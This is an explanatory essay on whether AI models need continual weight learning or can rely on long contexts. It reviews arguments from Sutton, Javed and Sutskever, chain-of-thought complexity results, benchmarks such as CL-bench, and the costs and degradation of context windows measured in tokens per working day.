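Sutton and Javed give a more general reason why learning can't stop, which they call the big world hypothesis. In a talk listed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed defined it as the claim that, for many problems, the world is multiple orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that this is obvious, because the world contains many other agents. Two equally complex systems can't fully model each other, let alone everything else. An agent therefore has to work with rough approximations. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so it has to adjust when it moves or its surroundings change.

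They conclude that training on synthetic data, which developers generate with programs, is a mistake. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation. Experts would have to work out how such a drone should fly before anyone could simulate the right training data. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies have trained mostly in simulation and done well. Javed replied that engineers had surely fixed those simulators several times after seeing failures on real roads, and he asked why the agent couldn't make the corrections itself. He doesn't object to simulators that agents build from their own experience and keep correcting.

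The argument so far shows that an agent has to keep changing, but not that its weights do, since a model's context also changes. The interviewer raised this with Sutton and Javed, suggesting that general skills could stay in the weights while personal details go in the context. Sutton answered that the weights of today's assistants never change, which is true but doesn't settle whether they need to. Javed gave a better answer. He accepted that context can hold some of what an agent learns, then described people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. Their brains rebuild a skill that depended on something that had been true all their lives and no longer is.

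A line in a file would not have helped these patients, so the example shows that some changes have to be made to the skill itself. It is less clear how often office work requires this. When a company changes its accounting rules, a reasoning model can read the new ones and apply them deliberately, even if its first guess still follows the old ones. Experiments are needed to show whether it can do so reliably when the old habit affects everything it does.

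Sutton also points out that weight learning created all the concepts a language model uses, and he wants that process to continue after release. If a new situation calls for a concept the model doesn't have, rearranging old ones in a chain of thought might not be enough. Recent mathematics partly supports this concern. In autumn 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, so reasoning can take a model well beyond what anyone has taught it. But the philosopher Toby Ord, in an essay that Patel quotes, sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics.

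The size of the world is also a problem for weight updates, because a model's weights are small compared with the world too. A commercial model serves millions of users in different parts of that world at once, and if they all shape the same weights, the result is an average that may suit none of them. Javed complained about this in Cursor's updates. He wants to teach his own version of a model something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what it learns. He thinks each user or company would need its own copy that keeps changing. Notes already provide separate memories at much lower cost, but only for what can be put into text.

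### Learning more from less

Sutskever thinks the underlying weakness is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*Ilya Sutskever*, interview by Patel, November 2025). He was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests yet had so little economic effect. He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

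Sutskever explained this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but even more so, because developers collect every known problem and then generate variations to train on. He suspects that companies also design training tasks with published tests in mind, which would raise scores more than general ability.

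Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He takes this as a sign that humans have a better learning algorithm. Part of it may be a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. A teenager learning to drive can tell at once that a turn went badly, whereas a simple reinforcement learning algorithm gets no feedback until the final score. Yet Sutskever thinks a value function would mainly save time, and that poor generalisation is the more fundamental problem. He has ideas about the missing principle but declined to discuss them, so nobody outside his company can judge them.

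In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel says that frontier models train on about a million times more data than a person learns from. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, so a million-fold difference corresponds to about 200 trillion tokens, which is within the range of tens to hundreds of trillions that frontier models train on. In response to the argument that evolution explains the gap, he points out that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store a frontier model's terabytes of weights.

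Larger models learn more from each token, so one might expect scale to close the gap. Patel answers with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. Adding weights shrinks only the N term. If a developer has split a fixed computing budget optimally between N and D, the N term is β/α times as large as the D term. An infinitely large model would eliminate the N term, so the D term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the error returned to its old level. With the published exponents, about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, the developer could reach the same error with about 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, and with either figure people would still be thousands of times more efficient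 with data.

Charlie O'Neill's *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts the number but objects that it measures "the wrong loop", because the calculation covers learning during training. For a model at work, the fairer comparison is with an educated adult on a task new to both. Patel thinks people still do much better in that comparison, and he suggests testing it by how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) also found little hard evidence that scaling was about to stop working. The autumn's mathematical results also count against the comparison with the first student, since no one can practise the solution to an open problem in advance.

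Even if Sutskever is right about generalisation, weights may not need to change after release. The second student already had the advantage before the 100 hours began. A developer who found the missing principle might use it in ordinary training and get a fixed model that learns very fast from its context. And a model that generalises poorly would probably learn only narrow lessons, even if it updated its weights every night.

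Sutskever separately argues for learning during deployment. He says humans lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead, and he imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that learns to be a programmer or a doctor. Today's models have little ability to build on experience, but they already have vast knowledge, so they have less to learn when deployed. Patel adds that copies of such a learner could work in different jobs and then merge what they had learned, which human workers cannot do. Copies can already pool written knowledge by sharing files. Merging changes to weights might also pool skills that nobody can put into words, but Cursor's updates do this only for one narrow skill, with data from a very large number of users.

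## What chain of thought can extract from new information

The optimists assume that a model can work out most of what it needs from material it is reading for the first time. Whether this is true depends on what a chain of thought can add to the material.

### Computation and observation

When a model reasons without tools, each token of its chain of thought comes from its weights, the text already in its context and usually some random sampling. Nothing arrives from outside while the model thinks, so the chain can't contain any information about the world that the weights and the context lacked. In the notation of information theory, with W for a fact about the world, C for the context, θ for the weights and Z for the chain of thought:

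I(W; Z | C, θ) = 0

Anyone who had C and θ, and unlimited time to think about them, would learn nothing more about W by reading Z.

Computation doesn't create information, but it can make existing information much easier to use. For example, a long number determines its prime factors, but a person given the number still has to work them out. Reasoning helps because nobody has unlimited time to find everything that follows from what they know. Lampinen and colleagues call such gains "learning by thinking", a phrase they take from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo.

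Tools let a model make new observations, and reasoning helps it choose which ones to make. In the invoice example, a search of old payments narrowed the signature limit to between €9,800 and €10,150. If the company's invoices range evenly up to €50,000, fewer than one in a hundred falls in that gap, and an assistant that waited for one would handle about 140 invoices before it turned up. If the assistant notices the gap, it can instead look for a past payment in that range or ask someone about the rule. Reasoning can therefore replace a lot of experience, as long as the missing observation exists somewhere the model can look. If the archive holds no such payment and nobody knows the rule, the assistant has to wait for a new invoice in that range.

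### What a longer chain can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, but only after the previous layer has finished. A model with 80 layers therefore runs about 80 steps in sequence before it produces its next token, however long the question is.

Some problems need more sequential steps as they get longer. If someone shuffles five numbered cups a thousand times, the effect of each shuffle depends on the order left by the previous one. A person would write down the new order after every shuffle, and a chain of thought lets a model do the same. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass through the layers can start from the last one's result.

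Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the amount this adds depends on how the number of written tokens grows with n, the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which probably excludes the shuffled cups |
| About log n | Little more, and probably not whether one-way roads connect two towns on a map |
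| About n | Any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, including the cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a class called P |

("Probably" stands for widely believed conjectures of complexity theory that nobody had proved when they wrote.) A more general result lies behind most of the table. If CoT(t) is the set of problems a transformer can solve by writing t tokens, and TIME(t) the set that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps, then

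TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

if one ignores logarithmic factors on the right. To prove the first part, Merrill and Sabharwal have the transformer write one token for each step of the Turing machine and look back through those tokens to recover what the machine has stored. This requires an idealised form of attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, and a slight change to the standard design.

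In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion under more realistic assumptions about rounding. They showed that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained small transformers on four kinds of problem. One was addition with remainders, which a network can do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for the simplest case. The other three were combining permutations (the cups again), squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a logic circuit. For these, the transformers needed only a few layers with a chain of thought, but needed many or failed altogether without one.

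These theorems support the optimists more than it may first appear. A learning procedure is also a computation, and most useful ones run in polynomial time, so a transformer with frozen weights could in principle carry one out on any data in its context by writing out the steps.

But the theorems only show that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and a model that could run a good learning procedure may use a cruder one. A polynomial number of steps can also be very large. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n³ is a trillion, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. The theorems also cover only single problems whose input contains everything needed for the answer. In the usual set-up, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes it, the model discards its scratch work before it answers, so nothing carries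 over to the next problem. Experiments are needed to find out how well real models learn from new text.

### Two facts in the context or in the weights

"All troff are glon" and "All glon are yomp" are two invented facts in the style of Lampinen and colleagues. A model must combine them to answer "What is the relationship between troff and yomp?" and reverse the first to answer "Which things are glon?"

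Neither question is hard when both sentences are in the context. For the first, the model can find the sentences that mention troff and yomp, see that they share the word "glon", and write that troff are glon, glon are yomp, and so troff are yomp. For the second, it can match "glon" in the question to "glon" in the first sentence and find "troff" right beside it. Word order hardly matters, because the model can look at the whole sentence.

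If a developer fine-tunes the model on the two sentences and then removes them from the context, training will have made "glon" more likely after "All troff are" and "yomp" more likely after "All glon are". A chain of thought may still combine the two facts. Starting from "troff", the model writes "glon", which puts that word back in its context, and from there it can recall "yomp". The reversed question starts from "glon", where training has made only "yomp" more likely, not "troff". The model could check the right answer if it produced it, but it can't reason from a fact it fails to recall.

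Experiments mostly support this. The celebrity test gave the most extreme result in the study by Lampinen and colleagues. In another test, they invented a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and gave Gemini 1.5 Flash ten versions of each with different introductions. The model had to choose between the correct reversal and its opposite. It did better with the comparisons in context than after fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin than with the celebrities. The researchers suspect that nonsense words interfere with the model's reasoning over long contexts. On 69 syllogisms like the one about troff, the fine-tuned model did better than chance, perhaps because some valid conclusions resemble word associations that training had strengthened. Putting the statements in context worked much better.

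Their largest test used 110 categories of animals and objects. The researchers kept the real relations between them but replaced the words with nonsense, and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. Here, putting the articles in context worked only moderately better than plain fine-tuning, which got some reversals right. Connected facts may have helped the fine-tuned model. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings has a clue that they are birds, even if it never saw the statement in that direction. This matters for real jobs, where facts are seldom as isolated as those about an invented celebrity. Context helped very little when the articles gave only a category's parent category and the model had to infer the rest.

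Lampinen and colleagues scored the model by which answer it rated most probable, so it wrote no reasoning, whether the facts were in its context or learned through fine-tuning. The advantage of having the facts in context therefore doesn't depend on a chain of thought. Their test doesn't show whether a chain of thought would help the model use the fine-tuned facts.

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) asked six versions of Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, to write out their reasoning before answering questions about made-up news. They wrote 75 news items about mathematics, programming, discoveries, records and world events, with five multiple-choice questions on each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The two smallest models struggled even with the news in context, but those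 with 3 billion weights or more did well. These larger models did poorly when the researchers instead fine-tuned them on short conversations that repeated each item.

So reasoning didn't close the gap, though the comparison may understate what fine-tuning can do. Park and colleagues report results from the best point in each training run. By the end of training, the accuracy of models given plain fine-tuning had almost always dropped to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing. The training had probably damaged their ability to answer in the required format, and perhaps their ability to reason. Training models on questions and answers they had written with the news in context brought the larger ones close to their in-context scores in mathematics and programming, but not in the other fields.

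A likely reason for the gap is that fine-tuning changes only what reduces the error on the training text. If the text always runs from troff to glon, learning to go from glon to troff doesn't reduce that error. In-context learning uses an ability developed throughout pre-training, on many passages where an earlier statement helps to predict a later one. The model also has the question when it uses the fact, so how it uses the fact can depend on what the question requires.

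Another result from Park and colleagues supports this explanation. When they put the news item before the questions and answers in each training conversation, the models retained almost nothing. The models could already read the answers off the item, so there was little error left for training to correct. Training can also interfere with learning from context. In many of their runs, as a model got better at answering from its weights, it temporarily got worse at using the same news in its context.

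Models use much of what they learned in pre-training very flexibly, and those facts typically appeared in the training data many times, in different wordings. These results therefore don't show that the weights are a poor place for facts in general. The experiments compare a fact in the model's context with one that appeared in its training data in only a few forms. Most facts that people encounter at work also come in only a few forms.

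For skills, though, training can work better than putting examples in context. In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) tried to teach small models to reason by putting worked examples in their contexts. The gains were modest, and accuracy on school mathematics fell as they added more examples. They then froze the weights and trained a short block of KV cache on a large set of examples. On the school problems, this scored 44.8 percentage points higher than the best set of examples in context. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights reached 41.9% with the trained cache, higher than after full fine-tuning. None of the methods helped much with competition mathematics, where scores stayed near 13%. A 2026 frontier model would probably get more out of the examples. These smaller models needed training to acquire the skill,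 but the training didn't have to change their weights.

### Learning an unfamiliar rulebook

Real work often involves a long document full of rules the model has never seen. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, tests how well models handle such material. (*Continual Learning Bench* is a different test with a similar abbreviation.) Experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the laws of a fictional country, the manual for a drone delivery system, or measurements that follow a law the model has to discover. The contexts come with 1,899 tasks in total, and each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to prepare. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so general knowledge is almost no help.

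The inputs average only about 10,000 tokens, well within any modern context window. But experts wrote an average of nearly 17 yes-or-no criteria per task, and a response must meet all of them to count, according to Epoch AI's description of the benchmark. If the chance of meeting each criterion were independent of the others, a model would need to meet about 96% of them to solve half of the tasks.

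In February 2026, ten reasoning models solved an average of 17.2% of tasks. GPT-5.1 solved the most, at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. Gemini 3 Pro solved 15.8%. Models did worst when they had to infer a law from data or work inside a simulated environment, averaging 11.8%. This is worrying for the optimists' case, because people learn much of their job by inferring unstated rules.

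Dou and colleagues sorted the failures into overlapping types. In 55% of GPT-5.1's failed answers, the model ignored something in the context, and in 62% it misapplied something. About a third broke a formatting rule. Better models ignored the context less often, but every model misapplied it in at least 60% of its failures. In one case, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told it to use a command that would override the safety checks. The model correctly refused, because the manual contained no such command. But the workflow it offered left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination.

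More thinking fixed few of these failures, which suggests that most of them didn't come from too little thinking. When Dou and colleagues raised GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, a net gain equal to about one in thirty of the tasks it had failed. The gains reached 5.9 percentage points on management tasks and on experimental data, so more effort helped with some inference from evidence. For GPT-5.2, on several kinds of task, more effort made little difference or made the results worse.

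Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, investigated why. At medium effort, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.6% of the tasks, so most failures were near misses. In 281 tasks they examined that the model failed by a single criterion, three-quarters of the missed criteria concerned a local rule about how to answer, such as a required label, an order of steps or a special case. For example, a user might ask the model to log anomalies in a stream of events, and a rule somewhere in the manual might require an exact warning phrase when an event number is skipped. A model that notices the skipped number but words the warning differently fails the task.

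Only 23% of such rules could be guessed from the question, but over 95% could be traced to the context. Better searching didn't help because a search looks for passages that resemble the question, and these rules usually don't. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods of retrieval, self-criticism and checking, and none beat the plain prompt by more than one percentage point.

They then had the model list the rules in the context before answering, draft an answer, check the draft against the list and repair it. GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1%, more than twice the gain from raising its reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Pro went from 16.1% to 22.3%, and Qwen3.5-27B from 14.1% to 19.4%. General self-criticism with the same amount of computation left GPT-5.1's score unchanged, so the content of the reasoning mattered more than its length. The prompt included sample lists from other tasks, which may have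 given the model some idea of what graders look for. In April, *From Context to Skills* (2026) reported similar gains from having models write notes on the skills each context required. GPT-5.1 improved from 21.1% to 25.8%, and GPT-4.1, an older model, from 11.1% to 16.5%.

The lists written by GPT-5.1 covered 94% of the criteria about local rules, so it could find nearly all the rules when asked, but it didn't do so reliably on its own. That is encouraging for the laboratories, because reinforcement learning is good at instilling habits like making a list first. But even with the list, GPT-5.1 failed 72% of the tasks. Part of the difficulty is following many new rules at once, which new employees also find hard but usually get better at.

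CL-bench scores for the strongest models of late 2026 are missing. AnotherWrapper's *LLM API Pricing Index* (2026), a model comparison site, ranked Tencent's Hy3 first on December 1 with 23.8%, ahead of MiniMax M3 with 20.5%. Hy3's score is well above the 17.2% that Tencent's HY 2.0 got in February. Tencent also built the test, and its *Hy3 preview* model card presents context learning as one of the model's strengths. The ranking shows that a cheap open model can now match the best score from February, but it can't show how far the frontier has moved because it includes none of the leading closed models.

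*LongSocialBench* (October 2026) tested models on long online discussion threads, with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 60.0% to 66.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 45.7% to 54.0%. GPT-5 gained 2.4 percentage points, Claude 4 gained nothing, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B lost 2.1. The newer Claude models gained more than the older ones, as one would expect if training is making reasoning about a context more useful. However, Sonnet 4.6 started almost nine points below Sonnet 4.5, so reasoning partly made up for a weak start. The effect also varied across the benchmark's six abilities. GPT-5 improved by 12 points on one and got 9 points worse on another.

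### Several tasks in one context

After months of work, an assistant's context would contain material from many different tasks. These tasks can interfere with each other, even though a model with fixed weights can't suffer catastrophic forgetting. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) shows how this interference happens in a simplified transformer.

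They imagine a prompt that contains several tasks in a row. Each task t has its own hidden rule, a set of numbers w_t that turns inputs into outputs, and the prompt gives M examples of it. The transformer has to infer the current rule from the examples. In the simplest case, after many examples, it ends up using approximately the average of all the rules so far:

ŵ_t ≈ (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_t) / t

Suppose the first task is to price deliveries at €2 per kilogram, and the second to price them for another customer at €4. On the second task, the model predicts about €3. If nine tasks at €2 come before one at €4, it predicts about €2.20.

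Part of the model's error comes from having too few examples, and this part shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M. Another part comes from the difference between the current task's rule and the average rule across tasks, and more examples of every task don't reduce it. Earlier tasks therefore help if their rules are similar to the current one, because they amount to extra examples, but they do lasting harm if their rules differ. When a user returns to an old task, the tasks that came after it affect it in the same way, because they have shifted the average.

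Li, Ding and Hu's claim that this interference is inevitable applies only to their simplified model, which has a single layer, no softmax and no chain of thought. Softmax lets a real transformer put most of its attention on a few relevant tokens and almost none on the rest. A real model with both price lists in its context would usually distinguish one customer's list from the other's.

Real models show signs of interference, however. Lampinen and colleagues found that it grew with the length of the context, and for their largest datasets they gave the model only an eighth of the documents at a time. On CL-bench, the models' scores fell as the input got longer, whether they reasoned a little or a lot. Longer inputs may be harder for other reasons too, but Zhong and colleagues found a more specific sign of interference. When they gave GPT-5.1 lists of rules that belonged to other tasks, it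 scored lower than it did with no list, even though the correct rules were still in the context.

Reasoning should offer some protection, because a model can state which rules apply before it uses them. Suppose the invoice assistant works for two subsidiaries, with limits of €10,000 and €20,000. It can first write down which subsidiary received the invoice. But it still has to find the matching rule among everything else it has kept, which gets harder as the record grows.

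## Whether a context window can hold months of experience

A record has to fit in the context window before a model's ability to find things in it matters. Whether months of work fit depends mostly on how many tokens each day of work takes up.

### Tokens per working day

Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI progress, estimated in 2025 that if a job produces 30,000 tokens of useful text a day, 15 million tokens would cover 500 days, which he considers more than enough for a new worker to become competent. He thinks a model needs to remember this text only as well as a person remembers a book they read a year ago, when they have usually kept what it taught but forgotten the wording.

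Epoch AI starts from the same 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers' worth of reading, and adds the worker's own thoughts. Thinking at the speed of speech for six hours produces another 60,000 tokens, and Epoch rounds the total to 100,000. For screen recordings, it assumes 250 tokens per image and two images a second, which comes to 14.4 million tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, the budget that Nesov spreads over 500 days would last just over one day.

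| What the record contains | Tokens per day | 1 million tokens last | 15 million tokens last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text read | 30,000 | 33 days | 500 days |
| Text read, plus thoughts | 100,000 | 10 days | 150 days |
| Screen recording | 14.4 million | 33 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |

Nesov accepts that his plan works only if the job is mostly text. Even then, an AI agent can fill a context faster than a human reader would, because everything it does goes into the record. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, had two models fix real software bugs while keeping the full history of each session. The median session was 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol. An agent that fixed twenty such bugs a day would use 15 million tokens in three to six weeks.

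### The size of the cache

For every token it reads, each layer of a transformer computes two kinds of vector. Later tokens compare themselves with the key to judge whether the earlier token is relevant, and take its content from the value. The KV cache stores both, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again for each new word. Attention runs in several parallel copies called heads, so the cache needs

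bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for key and value. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, that makes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. (These are the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which is where Patel's 320 kilobytes came from.) Fifteen million tokens then need about 4.9 terabytes.

That is a lot of memory for one worker, but not an absurd amount. Nesov noted that most models of early 2025 ran on machines with about one terabyte of fast memory, that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack has 14 terabytes, and that a system planned for data centres in 2028 should have 147. One 500-day record would take up a third of the rack's memory or a thirtieth of the later system's. Screen recordings would need far more. Epoch AI estimates that eight months of them would fit in 10 billion tokens, which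 at 0.33 megabytes each would fill 22 of the 2028 systems.

Newer designs need less memory. According to Belcak and colleagues, three out of four layers in Qwen 3.6 27B and Qwen 3 Coder Next use a mechanism called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running state of fixed size. Only the fourth layer has a cache that grows with the context, so the cache is about three-quarters smaller than with full attention in every layer. Step 3.7 Flash gets nearly the same saving by restricting three layers in four to the last 512 tokens. Storing each number in one byte instead of two, as Belcak and colleagues did for Kimi K2.6, halves the cache. A model that combined the two savings could keep Nesov's 15 million tokens in about 0.6 terabytes. But the fixed-size layers have to discard most of what passes through them, and the restricted layers can't look back beyond 512 tokens, so recalling an exact detail from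 last month depends mainly on the remaining quarter of the layers.

Long contexts also slow a model down, because it has to read through the cache again for each token it writes. Belcak and colleagues measured the cost on rented chips. Writing a token with a window of 256,000 tokens cost 3.6 times as much as with 16,000 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times for Qwen 3 Coder Next. Qwen's cost rises most despite its efficient layers, probably because it uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion weights for any one token, so reading the cache makes up a large share of a small total cost.

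Per-token prices don't always rise with context length. Claude Fable 5.2 costs the same per token across its whole window, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens for rereading stored context. Rereading a full million-token window at every action would therefore cost $200 over a thousand actions, excluding output. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists double the normal input price for GPT-6 Astra in the tier above 272,000 tokens. Rereading a million tokens in that tier costs $2, or $2,000 over a thousand actions. If a company offered a 15-million-token context at Anthropic's rate, rereading it would add $3 to every action.

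### Longer windows, or better ones

No leading company offers a context window that can hold months of experience. Epoch AI found that the longest context windows grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023 to June 2025, when its data end. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of two million tokens in May 2024. If that had grown thirtyfold a year, it would have reached about 10 billion tokens by November 2026, but Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 came out that month with one million each.

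The exception in Epoch AI's data is Llama 4 Scout, which Meta advertised in April 2025 as having a context window of ten million tokens. Epoch AI also estimated the longest input at which each model still scored 80% on two long-context tests, and for Scout this was about 460 tokens. So the advertised length can be close to meaningless. By the same measure, the usable length for the best models rose more than 250-fold in nine months, reaching about 877,000 tokens with the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The estimates are noisy (entries for the same model from that spring range from 14,000 to 123,000), but later results show the same trend.

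OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on MRCR, a test that hides eight similar items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. Between 512,000 and a million, it scored 96.3%, against 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GraphWalks is harder to pass by lookup alone, because the model has to follow links from point to point through a long list. On the harder of GraphWalks' two kinds of question, Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, according to Anthropic figures reported by Agentpedia, a website about AI agents. In November, Gemini 4 Neon reached 95.2% on GraphWalks across that range, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. The two models' GraphWalks results may not cover the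 same mix of questions, so they are only roughly comparable.

Developers seem to have spent two years making million-token context windows usable rather than offering longer ones. Nesov had expected the first public signs of failure in 2026 if usable length didn't improve. It has improved, up to a million tokens, which is a month of work at his rate and ten days at Epoch AI's. None of these tests goes as far as 15 million tokens.

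Epoch AI sees the long wait for results from long runs as the main obstacle besides cost. Running many experiments in parallel helps only partly, since researchers need the results of one batch to choose the next. Epoch AI quotes the researcher Noam Brown, who calls this perhaps the strongest reason to expect slow progress. The group still expects these obstacles to be overcome, and it thinks long contexts would justify their cost in other ways, such as by letting a model check long pieces of work or attempt training tasks that take weeks. It adds that companies would also have to record their work and give the model access to it.

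### Why quality falls before the window is full

Part of the explanation lies in softmax, the formula that divides a model's attention among the tokens in its context. Each token gets a relevance score, and its share of the attention is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Suppose one token matters and its score is 10 points above every other. Among n tokens its share is

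e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

which is 69% when n is 10,000 and 2% when n is a million. The irrelevant tokens score no better than before, but there are a hundred times as many of them. A model can compensate by raising the gap from 10 to about 14.6, but if it trained only on short texts, nothing pushed it to learn that. This fits Amodei's suggestion that models degrade when developers serve them at longer lengths than they trained them on. Real models have many heads and layers, so the effect is less stark than in the formula.

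Models also use material at the beginning and end of a context better than material in the middle, where nearly all of a months-long record would be. *General Decision Models* (2026) still found this pattern when it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 in October 2026 on contexts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Wording also matters. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares no words with the passage that answers it. Of 13 models that claimed windows of at least 128,000 tokens, 11 had lost more than half of their short-text accuracy by 32,000. These are older models, and GPT-4o, one of the better ones, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The same paper reports that when values in a text keep changing and the model has to give the current one, accuracy falls steadily with the number of updates, even if the text gets no longer. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect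 when it tracked two values and below 5% when it tracked 46. Accuracy improved with model size but not with the size of the context window. This is a problem for a running log of a job, because if the finance manager changes the signature limit six times in a year, a complete log contains six outdated limits as well as the current one.

Models make more things up in long contexts, as well as missing things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026) compared 26 models on documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the median model's accuracy was 10.4 percentage points lower on the longer documents. GLM 4.5 Air, one of the more careful models, invented answers about things that weren't in the documents 3.4% of the time at the shorter length and 12.4% at the longer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes software agents that, as a session goes on, reread files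 they have already processed, repeat commands that have already failed, and write redundant summaries that fill the context further.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on this dispute. It tested 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Models' overall scores were an average of 24.3% lower for lengths up to a million tokens than for lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7, with its reasoning switched off, lost 60.5%. Reasoning models generally held up better, and eleven of the fifteen lost less than a quarter, though Huang and colleagues caution that such models also differ in training.

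How much a model lost also depended on the ability tested, often as much as on the model itself. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, and its score for answering questions from documents fell from 75 to 31. But it still scored 98 at in-context learning, which the test measures by having a model sort new cases into categories after reading many labelled examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same split, scoring 98 for in-context learning while its retrieval score fell from 85 to 50. When a test was longer than a model's window, the testers cut out the middle, so some of the lost details may never have reached the model. These results are roughly what Nesov hoped for, a model that keeps what it learned from a text even after losing the exact words. But sorting cases is a simple skill, and an employer's reactions are rarely as clear and consistent as the test's labels.

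### Shorter contexts and searchable records

If a full context is expensive and unreliable, a harness can keep it short. Belcak and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. Whenever a session passed a token limit, the model had to summarise its progress, and a new session began with only the task and the summary. Across six sets of long tasks, with limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens, accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and the researchers estimate that costs fell by at least half. When the models had to summarise after every action, Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% of a standard set of software bugs, compared with 70.0% when it kept everything, and GPT 5.6 Sol solved 82.4%, compared with 84.4%.

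They also tried long documents, which they either placed in the context or left in files for the model to search. GPT 5.6 Sol did better with the files in every setting they tried, by up to 31 points. So a model can do better when it searches a record than when the record is placed in its context.

Belcak and colleagues conclude that long contexts are unnecessary, which goes further than their evidence. Most of the bug-fixing sessions would have fit in any modern context window, and every task started without any memory of earlier ones. Their results suggest that the working memory for one task can be small, but the experiments don't test whether six months of tasks can be summarized in a page.

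Over a longer period, repeated summarising becomes a problem because each summary is partly a summary of earlier ones. Suppose a harness summarises every 200,000 tokens, and a given detail has a 99% chance of surviving each time. After 15 million tokens and 75 summaries, the chance that the detail remains is 0.99⁷⁵, or about 47%. Belcak and colleagues give an example in which loss is certain. An agent keeps tossing a coin and may later have to report the result of any toss, but no summary of fixed length can hold every result. They propose keeping the full log outside the context and letting the agent search it.

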